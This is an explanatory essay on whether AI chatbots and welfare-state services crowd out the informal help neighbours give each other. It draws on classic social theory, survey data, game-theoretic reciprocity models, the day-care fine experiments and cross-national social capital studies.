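# Could AI That Meets Everyday Needs Crowd Out the Help People Give Each Other?

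## What is mutual aid, and what would it mean to crowd it out?

Mutual aid is unpaid help that people in a group give one another, expecting that others will help in turn. A new parent whose baby had a fever at eleven at night might once have rung the woman next door, who had raised three children and had some idea which temperatures were worrying. A month later, she might have asked the parent to feed her cat. The parent can now ask a chatbot and get a reply in seconds, without waking anyone or owing a favour. The reply may well be better than the neighbour's, but the neighbour also learned from the call that the parent was having a hard week and trusted her enough to ring.

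Critics have long argued that welfare states, charities, paid carers and banks weaken ties of this sort by meeting needs that people once met for each other. AI systems that offer advice, company and practical help raise the same concern, and they cover a wider range of needs than most of the older services did.

### The terms

Informal help is broader than mutual aid. It includes any unpaid help between relatives, friends, neighbours or colleagues, whether or not anyone returns it. A daughter who nurses her father through a long illness gives informal help even if neither of them expects him to return it. Some informal help is practical, meaning help with a task or a question, such as giving advice or information, running an errand or checking a job application. Some is emotional support, meaning listening, comfort and company. The call about the fever probably included both, and the parent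 might have had trouble saying which mattered more.

A formal service is help that a state, firm, charity or machine supplies under rules or for payment, without leaving the recipient owing anyone a favour. Examples include a public clinic, a hired childminder, a food bank and a chatbot. Food bank volunteers are a slightly awkward case because they are unpaid, but the person who collects a parcel is dealing with a charity and its rules, and has no reason to feel that the volunteer might later ask for a favour in return. Official statisticians therefore count volunteering through an organisation separately from favours between neighbours.

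Social capital means the networks, trust and norms of reciprocity that let people act together and call on one another. The political scientist Robert Putnam popularized the term in *Bowling Alone* (2000), his book on the decline of American clubs and associations. Social capital is a stock and help is a flow, so a person can have plenty of one and little of the other. A parent who has asked for nothing all year may still have five people to turn to, while another who asks constantly may be exhausting the goodwill of the only person they can ask.

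Reciprocity takes two forms. In direct reciprocity, I help the person who helped me, as when a neighbour advises a parent about a child's fever and the parent later feeds the neighbour's cat. In generalised reciprocity, I help you and expect that someone else will help me when I need it. People on a street who jump-start each other's cars rely on the generalised kind, because the person they help is seldom the one who later helps them. Direct reciprocity only requires two people to remember who helped whom, but generalised reciprocity depends on what people believe about how others in the area behave, and being helped or asked for help shapes that belief. A service that takes over some of these favours could therefore affect residents who never use it.

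### What counts as crowding out

Crowding out is a fall in informal help caused by the arrival or growth of a formal service. Economists use the phrase in a similar sense for government borrowing that displaces private investment. Crowding in is the opposite, a rise in informal help caused by the service. For instance, a chatbot might tell the parent that somebody should come and look at the baby's rash, prompting a call the parent would not otherwise have made.

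Suppose that a hundred new parents on a housing estate ring their neighbours a total of sixty times a month with questions about their babies. A chatbot becomes available, the parents ask it 400 questions a month, and the calls to neighbours drop to forty-five. The chatbot has crowded out at most fifteen calls, or fewer than four for every hundred questions it answers. The parents would have taken the other questions to a book, a search engine or a nurse, or kept them to themselves. If some families were moving away and the calls would have fallen to fifty anyway, the chatbot accounts for only five of the lost calls. To measure crowding out, a researcher would therefore have to compare the calls parents make with the calls they would have made without the chatbot, which nobody observes directly.

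Crowding out is harder to measure when there is specialisation, meaning that the formal service takes over some kinds of help and people give more of other kinds. The parents on the estate might stop ringing about fevers and start minding each other's children on Saturdays. A researcher who counted phone calls would report crowding out, while one who counted hours of help might report no change or a gain. Much of the disagreement in the older fields arises because researchers measured different kinds of help.

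### Three claims in one worry

People who voice the worry about AI usually run three claims together. Each needs its own evidence.

The replacement claim is that the service takes the place of help that people would otherwise have given. Testing it requires measuring how much people help each other with and without the service, and ruling out other causes of the difference. Heavy use of the service doesn't prove replacement, as the example of the 400 questions on the imaginary estate shows.

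Even if replacement does happen, it doesn't follow that fewer acts of help weaken the ties and trust between people. Two neighbours who stop asking each other about fevers may still chat over the fence, and may like each other more if they are no longer woken at night. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people tend to help those they already trust. A survey that finds helpful people are more trusting therefore can't show that helping built the trust. Studies that follow the same people over time, or experiments that randomly assign who gets the service, provide better evidence.

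The worry is fully justified only if weaker ties also leave people worse off in ways that the service does not repair. In the parent's case, a chatbot can advise a trip to the hospital, but it cannot sit with the older child while the parent drives there. If the parent has to ask a neighbour who is nearly a stranger, that neighbour may be less willing to help after a year without small favours between them. On the other hand, informal help can be a burden both to those who give it and to those who must ask, and some people are glad to be rid of it. Someone could consistently believe that chatbots replace calls to neighbours, and that neighbours know each other less well as a result, and still think the exchange a good one.

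### Tocqueville, Kropotkin and Nisbet

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, gave the argument its classic form in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). Americans seemed to him to form associations for everything, including building churches, founding schools and hospitals, and distributing books. A common proposal in his day was that as individual citizens grew weaker, the government should do more of what they no longer could. Tocqueville replied that the more a government stands in for associations, the more its citizens, "losing the notion of combining together", will need it to do so, and the more it will have to take on. The damage would also go beyond the practical, he believed, because feelings and ideas develop only through people's influence on one another. He also thought that small needs are what first draw people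 together. A man will hardly leave his own affairs for the destiny of the state, he argued, but a plan to run a road across the end of his land will get him dealing with his neighbours at once.

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, came to a similar view from the opposite end of politics. In most of *Mutual Aid* (1902), he argued against those followers of Darwin who saw nature as a war of each against all, using examples of cooperation among animals, villagers and medieval townspeople. Late in the book, he wrote that as people's duties to the modern state multiplied, they were "relieved from their obligations towards each other". His example resembles the case of the fever. In a medieval guild, two brothers had to take turns watching over a brother who fell ill, but in Kropotkin's own time it was enough to give a sick neighbour the address of the nearest paupers' hospital.

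Kropotkin's account is imperfect evidence for crowding out, though, for two reasons. He believed that the habit of mutual aid had survived everything the state had done to it, and he described at length the trade unions, clubs and poor city streets where he still found it. He also held that states had destroyed the older institutions by force, seizing the lands of village communities and the property of the guilds. This is suppression rather than crowding out, in which people would leave a guild because another service was more convenient.

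The conservative American sociologist Robert Nisbet set out the purest version of this argument in *The Quest for Community* (1953). He argued that families, parishes and neighbourhoods had held people's loyalty because people depended on them for schooling, a livelihood, and support in sickness and old age. Once the state and the large economy had taken over those functions, affection alone could not keep the groups strong. He compared hoping that it could to expecting the comradeship of a military unit to long outlast the abolition of war. In Nisbet's view, ties form because they are useful, and whatever removes that usefulness will in time remove the tie.

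Of the three, Nisbet's argument applies most directly to AI, because it doesn't depend on coercion. The parent is still free to ring next door but has less reason to. His argument is also the most open to a factual objection, since many friendships seem to last without either friend needing much from the other. None of the three writers measured how much help people gave before and after a service arrived, and all of them wrote about institutions that had already changed.

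### How many people help, and how many use AI

Every two years, the U.S. Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteering and national service, run a survey that asks Americans about helping their neighbours. The 2023 round reached more than 47,000 people aged 16 and over. AmeriCorps' *Renewed Engagement in American Civic Life* (2024) estimates that just over 54 percent of people in that age group, or 137.5 million, had informally helped their neighbours at least once in the previous year. Such help included house-sitting, watching each other's children and lending tools. The share had stayed at about half from 2017 to 2021; the U.S. Census Bureau (2024) gives 51.7 percent for 2019 and 54.2 percent for 2023. The 2025 round was released on December 1, 2026, but the announcement, as carried in Newsroom America's *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and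 Volunteering Survey* (2026), describes the questions and gives no rate of helping.

Most of this help is occasional. About a third of the helpers helped less than once a month, and only about one American in ten helped a neighbour a few times a week or more. AmeriCorps also asked whether people had talked or spent time with their neighbours. The share who had fell between 2017 and 2019 and has stayed near 70 percent since, even in 2023, when helping rose. National averages can hide a great deal, but these two did not move together, which is a reason to be cautious about judging the state of people's ties by the number of favours they do.

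England's figures look less encouraging. The *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026) found that 45 percent of people aged 16 and over had given unpaid help to someone other than a relative in the past year, and that 25 percent did so at least once a month. This help includes babysitting, keeping in touch with someone who has difficulty getting out, and doing their shopping. The yearly figure was 54 percent in 2020–21 and 46 percent in 2021–22, according to Civil Society's *Volunteering rates increase but still failing to meet pre-pandemic levels*. The 2020–21 figure comes from the first year of the pandemic, when many people were shopping for neighbours who could not go out. DCMS, the British government's culture department, also replaced its older Community Life Survey with the present one in October 2025, so small differences between years deserve little weight. The English and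 American rates are also hard to compare, because the English rate covers help to all non-relatives and the American rate covers only help to neighbours.

OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models reach more than one billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. The company launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022 and had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026. The billion-user total covers every purpose, from writing software to planning dinner, and does not measure how many users would otherwise have asked a person.

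The dates do not clearly support the worry. Most of England's fall came before ChatGPT existed. The American rise came in a period that included ChatGPT's first ten months, which was probably too early for an effect in either direction. The surveys are also poorly suited to this question. The agencies' published examples are mostly errands, childminding and lending objects, which a chatbot cannot do. Respondents could easily forget to mention a favour such as a two-minute call about a fever.

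AI may also be giving help that no person would have given. Freeland Fisher, in *What if AI always wins?*, an essay on human connection, argues that AI competes best with people in the areas they have already neglected. She says that only 12 percent of neighbours help each other at least weekly, a figure she gives no source for but which is close to the AmeriCorps result, and that 37 percent of people have a mentor although 76 percent think mentors are important. If she is right, a good part of what chatbots now provide replaces no human help. She still worries that people who turn to AI because no one else is available may get out of the habit of asking others for help, while those around them lose practice at responding.

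## Why would a better service weaken help between people?

How a chatbot or a public benefit affects the help people give each other depends partly on why they give it. A neighbour who advises on a baby's fever because she worries about the baby may react differently from one who wants her cat fed in return. Economists have worked out several accounts of why people help, mostly to explain why relatives or villagers give each other money. In some of these accounts, losing the help hurts nobody, but in others both sides end up worse off even though each chose freely.

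### Concern for the other person

The economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro each published a model in 1974 in which relatives give to one another because they care about one another's welfare. The main prediction is that when the recipient's income rises, the giver sends less, because the recipient needs it less (Nikolov and Bonci, 2020, *Do Public Program Benefits Crowd Out Private Transfers in Developing Countries?*).

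Suppose a daughter has 500 a month, her father has 300, and she wants them to have the same. She sends him 100, which leaves each with 400. The state then taxes her 60 and pays him a benefit of 60. She now has 440 and he has 360, so she sends only 40, which again leaves each with 400. The benefit has crowded out an equal amount of her giving.

That result holds only if the daughter pays for the benefit. If other taxpayers pay, she still has 500 while he has 360, so she sends 70 and each ends up with 430. Her gift falls by half the benefit, and both gain. A chatbot resembles this second case, since the neighbour doesn't pay for the parent's use of it. If she helped only out of concern for the baby, she will help less once the parent has good advice from elsewhere, and nobody will be worse off.

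Complete crowding out also requires unusual donors. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, a summary of research by the economist James Andreoni, describes donors who care only about their own spending and the charity's, and who don't mind whether their money arrives as a gift or a tax. Andreoni calls the private satisfaction of giving a "warm glow". If the daughter feels it, paying 60 in tax doesn't fully replace giving 60 herself, so she will cut her gift by less than 60.

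Warm glow explains why crowding out is usually partial, but it doesn't tell us how much less people will help. The reduction could offset almost none of the new service's benefit or almost all of it. Andreoni says much remains to be learned about where the glow comes from. It might come from the act of giving, from looking generous, or from the father's thanks, and a new service could affect each of these differently.

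### Payment in kind

The daughter's 100 may also be a payment. Douglas Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers in 1985, and Donald Cox in 1987, modelled gifts within families as money given in exchange for visits, chores or care. If the father looks after his grandchildren every Tuesday, a benefit of 60 makes him less dependent on his daughter's money, and he might want 120 to continue. If she pays it, the benefit has crowded gifts in. If she decides that a nursery is better value, both her gifts and his childcare stop.

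The exchange account therefore allows a change in either direction, which makes it harder to refute than the altruistic one. Researchers can still look for gifts that rise with the recipient's income, which are difficult to explain by concern alone. Nikolov and Bonci also describe a model in which concern dominates while the recipient is poor and exchange takes over as the recipient becomes better off. In that case, the same benefit could reduce gifts to one family and raise them in another. Children who hope to inherit may keep sending their parents money whatever the state does.

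The effect of a service depends on which side of the exchange it strengthens. A pension puts the father in a better position to ask for more, but an AI tutor that keeps the grandchildren occupied on Tuesdays weakens his position, because his daughter can now manage without his help. He may then lose both the money and the visits, even though they are as fond of each other as before.

### Help that depends on being helped later

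Many favours pass between people who are not especially close and are not repaid right away. *Reciprocity Without Commitment* (Coate and Ravallion, 1993) studies how farming households in poor countries can insure one another when no court will enforce the promise. In its model, two self-interested households have incomes that rise and fall independently, and each helps the other through bad times because it expects to need help itself. *Gift-Giving, Quasi-Credit and Reciprocity* (Thomas and Worrall, 2002) states that one person helps another only if the benefits of expected future help outweigh the cost of helping now.

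A simplified version with two neighbours shows how a service can upset this arrangement. In each period exactly one of them needs a favour, and each is equally likely to be the one. The favour is worth b = 10 to her and takes time and trouble worth c = 6 from the other. While they help each other, each receives 10 half the time and gives up 6 half the time, for an average gain of 2 a period. If either refuses, the arrangement ends for good. A service is also available, worth s to the person in need after any price or bother, and it requires nothing from the neighbour. If the arrangement ended, each would use the service whenever she needed help and would gain s/2 a period on average.

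Consider the neighbour whose phone is ringing. Helping costs her 6 today. In return she keeps the arrangement, which from the next period on is worth ½(b − c − s) more to her per period than relying on the service. She gives later benefits less weight, partly because one of them may move away, so each period counts for d = 0.9 of the one before it. The weights 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on add up to d/(1 − d) = 9. She will help if

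c ≤ [d/(1 − d)] · ½(b − c − s),

which with these numbers is 6 ≤ 4.5(4 − s). When there is no service, the right-hand side is 18 and help is secure. As the service improves, the right-hand side shrinks, and once s exceeds about 2.67 it is less than 6.

At s = 3, the neighbours stop helping each other, and each averages 1.5 a period instead of 2, because the service produces a net gain of only 3 where each favour produced 4. Both would sign a contract to keep helping, but people don't write contracts for favours like feeding a cat. Without one, each can see that the other will do better by refusing the next time it is her turn to help, so neither has a reason to help now. Any value of s between 2.67 and 4 leaves both neighbours worse off in this way. The loss is greatest just above 2.67, where each neighbour's average falls by a third.

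When s is above 4, the service is worth more than the favours for the task alone, but the favours may have had other benefits. The neighbour who comes round about the fever may notice that the parent isn't coping and tell a friend, or other residents may see the favour and think better of the street. These side benefits could be large if friendship itself depends on being needed. Suppose they are worth e per favour and the two neighbours ignore them when deciding whether to help. Help then brings the community 4 + e a period and the service brings it s, so the loss extends up to s = 4 + e. The table uses e = 2.

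| Value of the service (s) | Do the neighbours still help? | Average gain per neighbour | Total for the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | No | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | No | 2.5 | 5 |
| 7 | No | 3.5 | 7 |

The case of s = 5 would be the hardest to detect, because both neighbours are better off on the task and would probably say in a survey that they were pleased with the service, even though the community as a whole is worse off.

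The threshold depends heavily on how long people expect to know each other. Help survives until s passes about 3.37 when d = 0.95, but only until s passes 1 when d = 0.8. If d is below 0.75, the neighbours won't help each other even without the service. A mediocre service should do the most harm where neighbours often move but still help each other a little.

The model also leaves out affection. If refusing made the neighbour feel guilty, and the guilt was as unpleasant as losing 1.5, help would survive at s = 3. Less burdensome favours would survive too, up to a burden of about 5.7, so real neighbours might drop the tiresome favours and keep the easy ones. The example proves only that a worse service can drive out better help, and finding out how often this happens would require evidence.

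Economists have found the same possibility in fuller models. *Consumption smoothing in island economies* (Attanasio and Ríos-Rull, 2000) models people who cannot commit to helping one another, and finds that compulsory public insurance against shocks that hit their whole community can leave them better or worse off.

### When the alternative grows

The two neighbours take the quality of the service as given. Kranton's *Reciprocal Exchange* (1996) lets the quality of the alternative depend on how many people have already turned to it. In her model, some people trade favours with one partner they know well, and others buy and sell for money among strangers. People in the market have to search for someone who has what they want, and they find each other sooner when there are more of them.

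A larger market weakens help within pairs because someone who lets her partner down can more easily get what she needs elsewhere, so losing the partner is a lighter punishment. Partners respond by doing only smaller favours for each other, and in some cases the market becomes so large that they stop altogether. Kranton's pairs exist from the start, so a shortage of partners doesn't cause this decline, although it would matter in a community where people find help through chance meetings.

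Each new generation in the model chooses whichever way of trading did better in the previous period, so everyone ends up trading the same way. Which way that is can depend on how large the market was at the start. If it starts large enough, it can eliminate reciprocal exchange even where everyone would have been better off keeping it. This happens when people's needs are similar enough that a partner can often meet them, but not so similar that reciprocal exchange would survive a market of any size.

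Kranton's best-known example comes from John Yellen's 1990 account of the !Kung, a people of the Kalahari desert. !Kung hunters shared the meat of large animals, which obliged the recipients to return the favour later. Pairs of unrelated people gave each other knives or spears at irregular intervals, so one always owed the other. Huts faced the middle of the camp, and everyone could see what everyone else was eating. After the government of Botswana encouraged trade with them, the !Kung began to keep goods for themselves. Their huts no longer faced inward, and they moved their hearths inside.

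The !Kung's story fits the model well, but the change had other possible causes. Trade also brought goods that no exchange partner could have supplied, which Kranton treats as a second cause, and the !Kung were taking up farming at the same time. We can't tell from one people's history how much of the change came from the lighter punishment for not sharing.

In the model, people can also make the reverse mistake and go on trading favours when a market would serve them better. Kranton's example is Cairo, where, according to the political scientist Diane Singerman, people used personal connections to get jobs, credit and subsidised goods. When officials handed out jobs and laundry soap through their connections, less was left for everyone else, who then needed connections too. A service that broke up such a system would reduce mutual aid but might still be a great improvement, especially for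 people without useful connections.

If Kranton is right, help between people may change little for a long time as a service spreads and then fall quickly, and similar towns may end up with very different amounts of it. People who never use the service would also lose help. It is less clear that AI would have this effect, because a market needs many buyers and sellers, while a chatbot can answer the parent's question just as quickly whether or not anyone else on the estate uses it. The feedback would have to come from something else, such as neighbours getting out of practice at giving advice.

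### Changed ideas of what people owe

In all of these accounts, people's circumstances change while their motives stay the same, but a service might instead change their motives. Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, made the classic case for this kind of effect in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He compared Britain, where people gave blood unpaid, with the United States, where many sold it, and argued that a market in blood discouraged giving and weakened the sense of community. He also thought it produced worse blood, since people who needed the money had a reason to hide illnesses such as hepatitis.

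The economist Kenneth Arrow replied in 1972 that Titmuss had not explained why allowing some people to sell blood should make others less willing to give it. The philosopher Peter Singer suggested the next year that once blood is on sale, a donor is merely saving somebody money. Titmuss's evidence could not settle the question, because Britain and the United States differed in many ways besides whether blood could be sold.

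In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) report a 20-week experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and when they were late, a teacher had to wait. At the start of the fifth week, six centres picked at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under three dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. For comparison, an hour of babysitting cost 15 to 20 shekels.

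Lateness went up. The six centres averaged 8.0 late arrivals a week each before the fine and 16.4 while it was in force. They dropped the fine after twelve weeks, and over the next four weeks the average was 18.7. At the four centres that never had a fine, the averages for the same three periods were 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations for the increased lateness and could not rule out either. Parents may have seen a teacher's waiting as a kindness to accept with restraint, and then, once there was a fine, as a service they could buy as often as they liked. Alternatively, because the contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, some may have feared that the centre would expel their child, then learned from the small fine that the consequences were minor. Only the first explanation supports the worry about mutual aid. It also requires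 the assumption that people continue to treat something as a commodity once they have paid for it, because lateness stayed high after the fine was removed.

The study became famous, and the Israeli game theorist Ariel Rubinstein criticized it sharply. He complained, in remarks quoted by the economics website Econlib in 2005, that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to speak to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with records for each family and with managers who had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose when the fine was introduced and did not fall when it ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before the fine.

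This answers much of the doubt about the day-care centres, but the effect has not appeared everywhere. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task and left a partner with extra work if they failed to do it. A charge for failing, paid to the partner, made no difference on average, but it made the more public-spirited participants less likely to do the task and the more selfish ones more likely. When the charge went to the experimenter instead, so that it looked like a penalty rather than compensation, the public-spirited participants did the task more often.

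Larger fines can also deter people. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found, partly from Israeli data, that drivers ran far fewer red lights after the fine increased. Those drivers already knew that running a light had a price, whereas the day-care parents were learning for the first time that lateness had one and that it was low.

None of these experiments introduced a rival source of help, so they bear on AI only by analogy. If the analogy holds, AI would change what neighbours consider reasonable. Once everyone has a chatbot, a parent who rings next door at eleven at night to ask about a fever might seem inconsiderate, and the neighbour might wonder why the parent hadn't just looked it up. Such a change would be hard to undo. The day-care parents did not go back to being punctual, whereas the daughter in Becker's example would return to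 sending 100 as soon as the benefit stopped.

### Why a service might increase help

Services also save people time and money, some of which they can spend on each other. In the example where other taxpayers pay for the father's benefit, the daughter has 30 more a month and might use it to help a friend. A parent who finishes a benefits form in ten minutes instead of an evening could visit her mother. She could also watch television, so the saving makes more help possible but not certain.

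A service may also make helping easier. Someone who has promised to fix a neighbour's tap, for instance, can ask a chatbot which washer to buy. Suppose s is again 3, the level at which the two neighbours stopped helping each other, but the service also lowers the cost of a favour from 6 to 5. The condition is now 5 ≤ 4.5(10 − 5 − 3) = 9, so they keep helping each other. Each neighbour averages 2.5 a period, more than before the service existed.

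Asking may become less unpleasant too. In his survey *Reciprocity*, Serge-Christophe Kolm lists the wish to avoid moral debt among the reasons people return favours, and the same wish presumably stops some people from asking for them. A parent who has settled the simple questions with AI can ask her neighbour only the one that matters. She can also feel more at ease asking, because both know she can turn elsewhere if the neighbour says no.

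People seldom give unless someone asks. Andreoni and two colleagues tested this with Salvation Army bell ringers outside a suburban grocery store. When ringers stood at both main entrances, donations nearly doubled if they said "Please give today" instead of only ringing the bell. When a ringer who spoke stood at just one of those entrances, traffic through the other rose by 30 percent. The shoppers were giving to a charity at a stranger's request, so the figures don't apply directly to help between neighbours. But they suggest that a service that spares people from asking could reduce help even if everyone remained just as willing to give it. They also suggest that some people would be relieved not to be asked.

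The last reason for optimism is that services may take over what people do badly. *Between State and Market* (1999) reports that informal insurance in low-income countries is often weak, and that poor households have trouble coping even with misfortunes that strike only a few families at a time. Nikolov and Bonci add that an earthquake hits a person's friends, relatives and neighbours at once, so none of them has much to spare. A government can pay for earthquake damage and leave the neighbours to help with a broken leg. A chatbot could explain the dosage on a medicine bottle, which a neighbour might get wrong, while the neighbour minds the older child.

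This division of labour works less well if small favours help sustain large ones. Suppose that in every period one of two neighbours needs a small favour, worth 3 and costing 1, and that in one period in four one of them also needs a large favour, worth 10 and costing 6. Together the favours are worth an average of 1.5 a period to each neighbour, which is ample reason to keep helping. The large favours alone are worth only 0.5 a period. Nine times that is 4.5, less than the 6 that a large favour costs, so without the small favours the neighbours would stop doing the large ones.

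Now suppose a service handles only the small favours and is worth 2.5 each time, more than the net gain of 2 from a neighbour's small favour. The large favours stop as well, so each neighbour's average gain falls from 1.5 to 1.25. The parent gets better advice about fevers but can no longer count on anyone for a lift to the hospital.

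## Do people in generous welfare states trust and help each other less?

Surveys mostly find that Danes and Swedes have stronger social ties than Greeks or Portuguese, whose governments do less. If Nisbet was right, their ties should be weaker, because the Scandinavian state does a great deal that relatives, parishes and neighbours once did. These findings count against the idea that welfare states destroy trust, but they are poor evidence that welfare states create it, and hardly any of the surveys asked about favours between neighbours.

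### Eight measures of social capital

*The social capital of European welfare states*, by the sociologists van Oorschot and Arts (2005), used the answers of 28,894 people in 23 countries to the European Values Study of 1999/2000. They divided social capital into eight parts, which were only weakly related, with no correlation between any two scales above 0.2. They then looked at how each part varied with social spending, which is government spending on pensions, health, unemployment and similar benefits as a share of GDP.

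| Part of social capital | Correlation with spending, 23 countries | Same, adjusted for GDP per head | Coefficient for individuals, after many adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in public institutions | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Trust in other people | 0.63 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| Passive membership of associations | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Active membership of associations | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Ties with friends | 0.61 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
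| Ties with family | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Political engagement | −0.06 | 0.21 | −0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

In the first column, five of the eight parts are clearly higher where governments spend more, and none is clearly lower. But rich countries spend more, and wealth might raise trust by itself. When van Oorschot and Arts adjusted for GDP per head, all five links shrank and none remained statistically significant. Spending and wealth are so closely correlated (0.78) that their effects are hard to separate with data from 23 countries.

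The last column compares individuals and adjusts for their age, education, income and religion, and for their country's wealth, inequality and type of welfare state. (The family row does not adjust for national wealth.) Some associations change sign after these adjustments. For instance, trust in other people is slightly lower where spending is higher, but still highest in Scandinavia. Van Oorschot and Arts therefore called the evidence on trust mixed. They found clear crowding out only for trustworthiness, where the results for spending and type of welfare state agreed.

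Their trustworthiness scale measures whether people think it can be justified to claim benefits they aren't entitled to, cheat on tax, lie in their own interest or take a bribe. Two of these concern the welfare state's money, and none concerns letting down a neighbour. The Scandinavians also had the highest average score of any group before adjustment. They look less trustworthy only relative to what their wealth and Protestantism would predict.

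All of these differences are small. The country characteristics, including wealth and religion, together explained 3 to 7 percent of the variation among individuals on each scale. A more serious limitation for studying mutual aid is that none of the scales counts acts of help. The friendship scale covers how much time people spend with friends and how important friends are to them, so someone could score highly without ever asking a friend to mind a child.

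### Volunteering, favours and concern

Gundelach, Freitag and Stadelmann-Steffen (2010), in *Making or breaking informal volunteering*, came closer to measuring mutual aid. They compared informal volunteering, which is unpaid help outside organisations, across Swiss cantons and found that the size of the local welfare state had no significant effect. Language, culture and urbanisation better explained the differences. Comparing cantons avoids many of the differences between countries, but their welfare states also vary less than those of countries.

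More researchers have studied volunteering through organisations, where the results depend on what the volunteers do. In *Social volunteering in welfare states*, Stadelmann-Steffen (2011) looked separately at unpaid work in areas where the state is also active, such as social welfare, health, and local action on poverty and housing. People did less of this work where welfare spending was higher, while other kinds of volunteering showed no significant fall. Better-off people accounted for the decline, and worse-off people volunteered more. In *Crowding out and in*, a blog post about the study, Norton doubts that either result should decide policy. He argues that welfare states arose because voluntary help was too small for the problem, and that getting poor people to volunteer a little more would be a strange reason to spend billions.

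Studies that combine all kinds of volunteering tend to find crowding in. *Crafting Social Integration?* (Ackermann, Erhardt and Freitag, 2023) used a 2017/2018 survey of 23 European countries to estimate that the share of people who volunteer rises from 16.5 percent at the lowest level of social spending to 35.1 percent at the highest. If benefits encourage volunteering by giving people time and security, the people who receive them should respond most. This was true of retired people, for whom the link between pension spending and volunteering was more than twice as strong as for everyone else. Unemployed people did not respond in the same way to unemployment benefits, perhaps because stigma kept them at home. De Wit (2017) found a similar pattern for donations, with more donors in generous welfare states, who gave similar amounts to donors elsewhere.

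A survey of people's feelings gave the critics the most support. In *Welfare state effects on social capital and informal solidarity*, van Oorschot, Arts and Halman (2005) examined how concerned people in 14 EU countries said they were about the living conditions of various groups. Where social spending was higher, people reported less concern for the old, sick and disabled (a correlation of −0.59) and for the unemployed (−0.60). But social capital as a whole, measured by trust and participation, rose with spending (0.81). Concern for immigrants, for whom welfare states did less, was only weakly linked to spending. The researchers took this as a sign that people had left certain groups to the state rather than become more selfish in general.

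But a Swede who says she isn't very worried about how pensioners live may simply have noticed that they live fairly well. The daughter in Becker's model similarly sends her father less because he needs less. The results for the unemployed are also mixed. After adjustments, people were more concerned about them in countries that spent more on unemployment benefits specifically, even though higher total spending went with less concern.

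### Universal and means-tested services

The political scientists Staffan Kumlin and Bo Rothstein argued in 2005, using Swedish surveys, that the design of a welfare state matters more than its size. Under a universal scheme, such as a child benefit that every family receives, officials have little to decide and parents don't have to prove need. A means-tested scheme pays only people who are poor enough, so officials have to check who qualifies. This gives applicants a reason to hide income and officials a reason to suspect them, and neighbours may wonder whether the family next door is cheating. Kumlin and Rothstein thought that people judge from such dealings how far they can trust others in general, so universal services would build trust and means-tested ones would erode it.

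Van Oorschot and Arts believed their results supported this argument, since trust was highest in Scandinavia, where universal schemes are common. This is weak evidence, because they did not compare people who had claimed different kinds of benefit. Even that comparison could mislead, because people who apply for means-tested help have often just lost a job or a marriage, which could make them less trusting however officials treated them.

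The argument does at least expose a weakness in the usual measure of generosity, which is social spending as a share of GDP. Suppose two countries both pay unemployed people half the average wage. If unemployment is 4 percent in one and 12 percent in the other, the second spends about three times as much of its GDP on these benefits without being more generous. The share also rises in a recession, even if benefits stay the same, because GDP falls. A researcher who measures generosity by spending may therefore attribute the effects of unemployment or hardship to the welfare state.

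Emanuele Ferragina's *The welfare state and social capital in Europe*, which covers the 1990s and 2000s, separates the generosity of welfare states from their size. It uses structural equation modelling, which treats social capital as a hidden quantity behind several survey answers and estimates its links to several causes at once. Generous welfare states had more social capital and large ones had less, but the link with generosity was much stronger. A conference paper on the same question, *Universalism ‘Crowds in', Size ‘Crowds out'*, reports the most favourable results for states that combined contained spending with high decommodification, the degree to which a household can keep up an acceptable standard of living without relying on the market.

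The negative link between the size of a welfare state and social capital doesn't necessarily mean that spending does the damage. A country that spends more than its neighbour on equally generous benefits probably has more people who are old, ill or out of work, and their troubles could be lowering social capital. Ferragina also singled out Sweden as an exceptional case of decline, which weakens the use of Scandinavia as proof that universal services sustain trust.

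Universal provision may raise average social capital without helping people with the fewest social ties catch up. Wigley's doctoral thesis, *The welfare state and social capital in Europe* (2019), found that generous and universal provision mattered for social capital but did little to narrow the gaps between socioeconomic groups.

### The American case for crowding out

*Does Government Crowd Out Social Capital?* (2022), a report by the Republican members of the U.S. Congress's Joint Economic Committee, argues instead that it does. The report first notes that U.S. government spending per person, adjusted for inflation, rose about twentyfold between 1929 and 2019, and that religious membership, marriage and trust began to fall around the 1960s and 1970s, when social programmes were growing fastest.

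Much else changed in those decades, and JEC Republicans themselves list television, suburban sprawl and two-career families among the possible causes. Other countries' histories don't fit the pattern well either. Van Oorschot and Arts cite work by Rothstein showing that trust and voluntary activity rose in Sweden while the country was building its welfare state. They also cite a Dutch study that found no decline over 40 years in trust or in help within families and neighbourhoods.

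The American report's new evidence concerns food aid. For each county, JEC Republicans calculated the share of households below the poverty line that received benefits from SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, and compared it with an index of the county's social capital. Counties with higher uptake tended to have less social capital. The correlation was −0.40, so differences in uptake could account for 16 percent of the variation in the index. The pattern also held among counties within the same state.

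But uptake measures how many families claim help, not how much the government offers. Federal law largely sets the terms of SNAP, so a poor family in a county with low uptake could usually claim much the same benefit as one elsewhere. Fewer families may claim because churches and relatives already feed them, in which case strong ties are a cause of low uptake rather than a result of it. JEC Republicans acknowledge this possibility. They also acknowledge that, among other measures of the size of government, only a count of regulations shows a systematic link with social capital at the state level.

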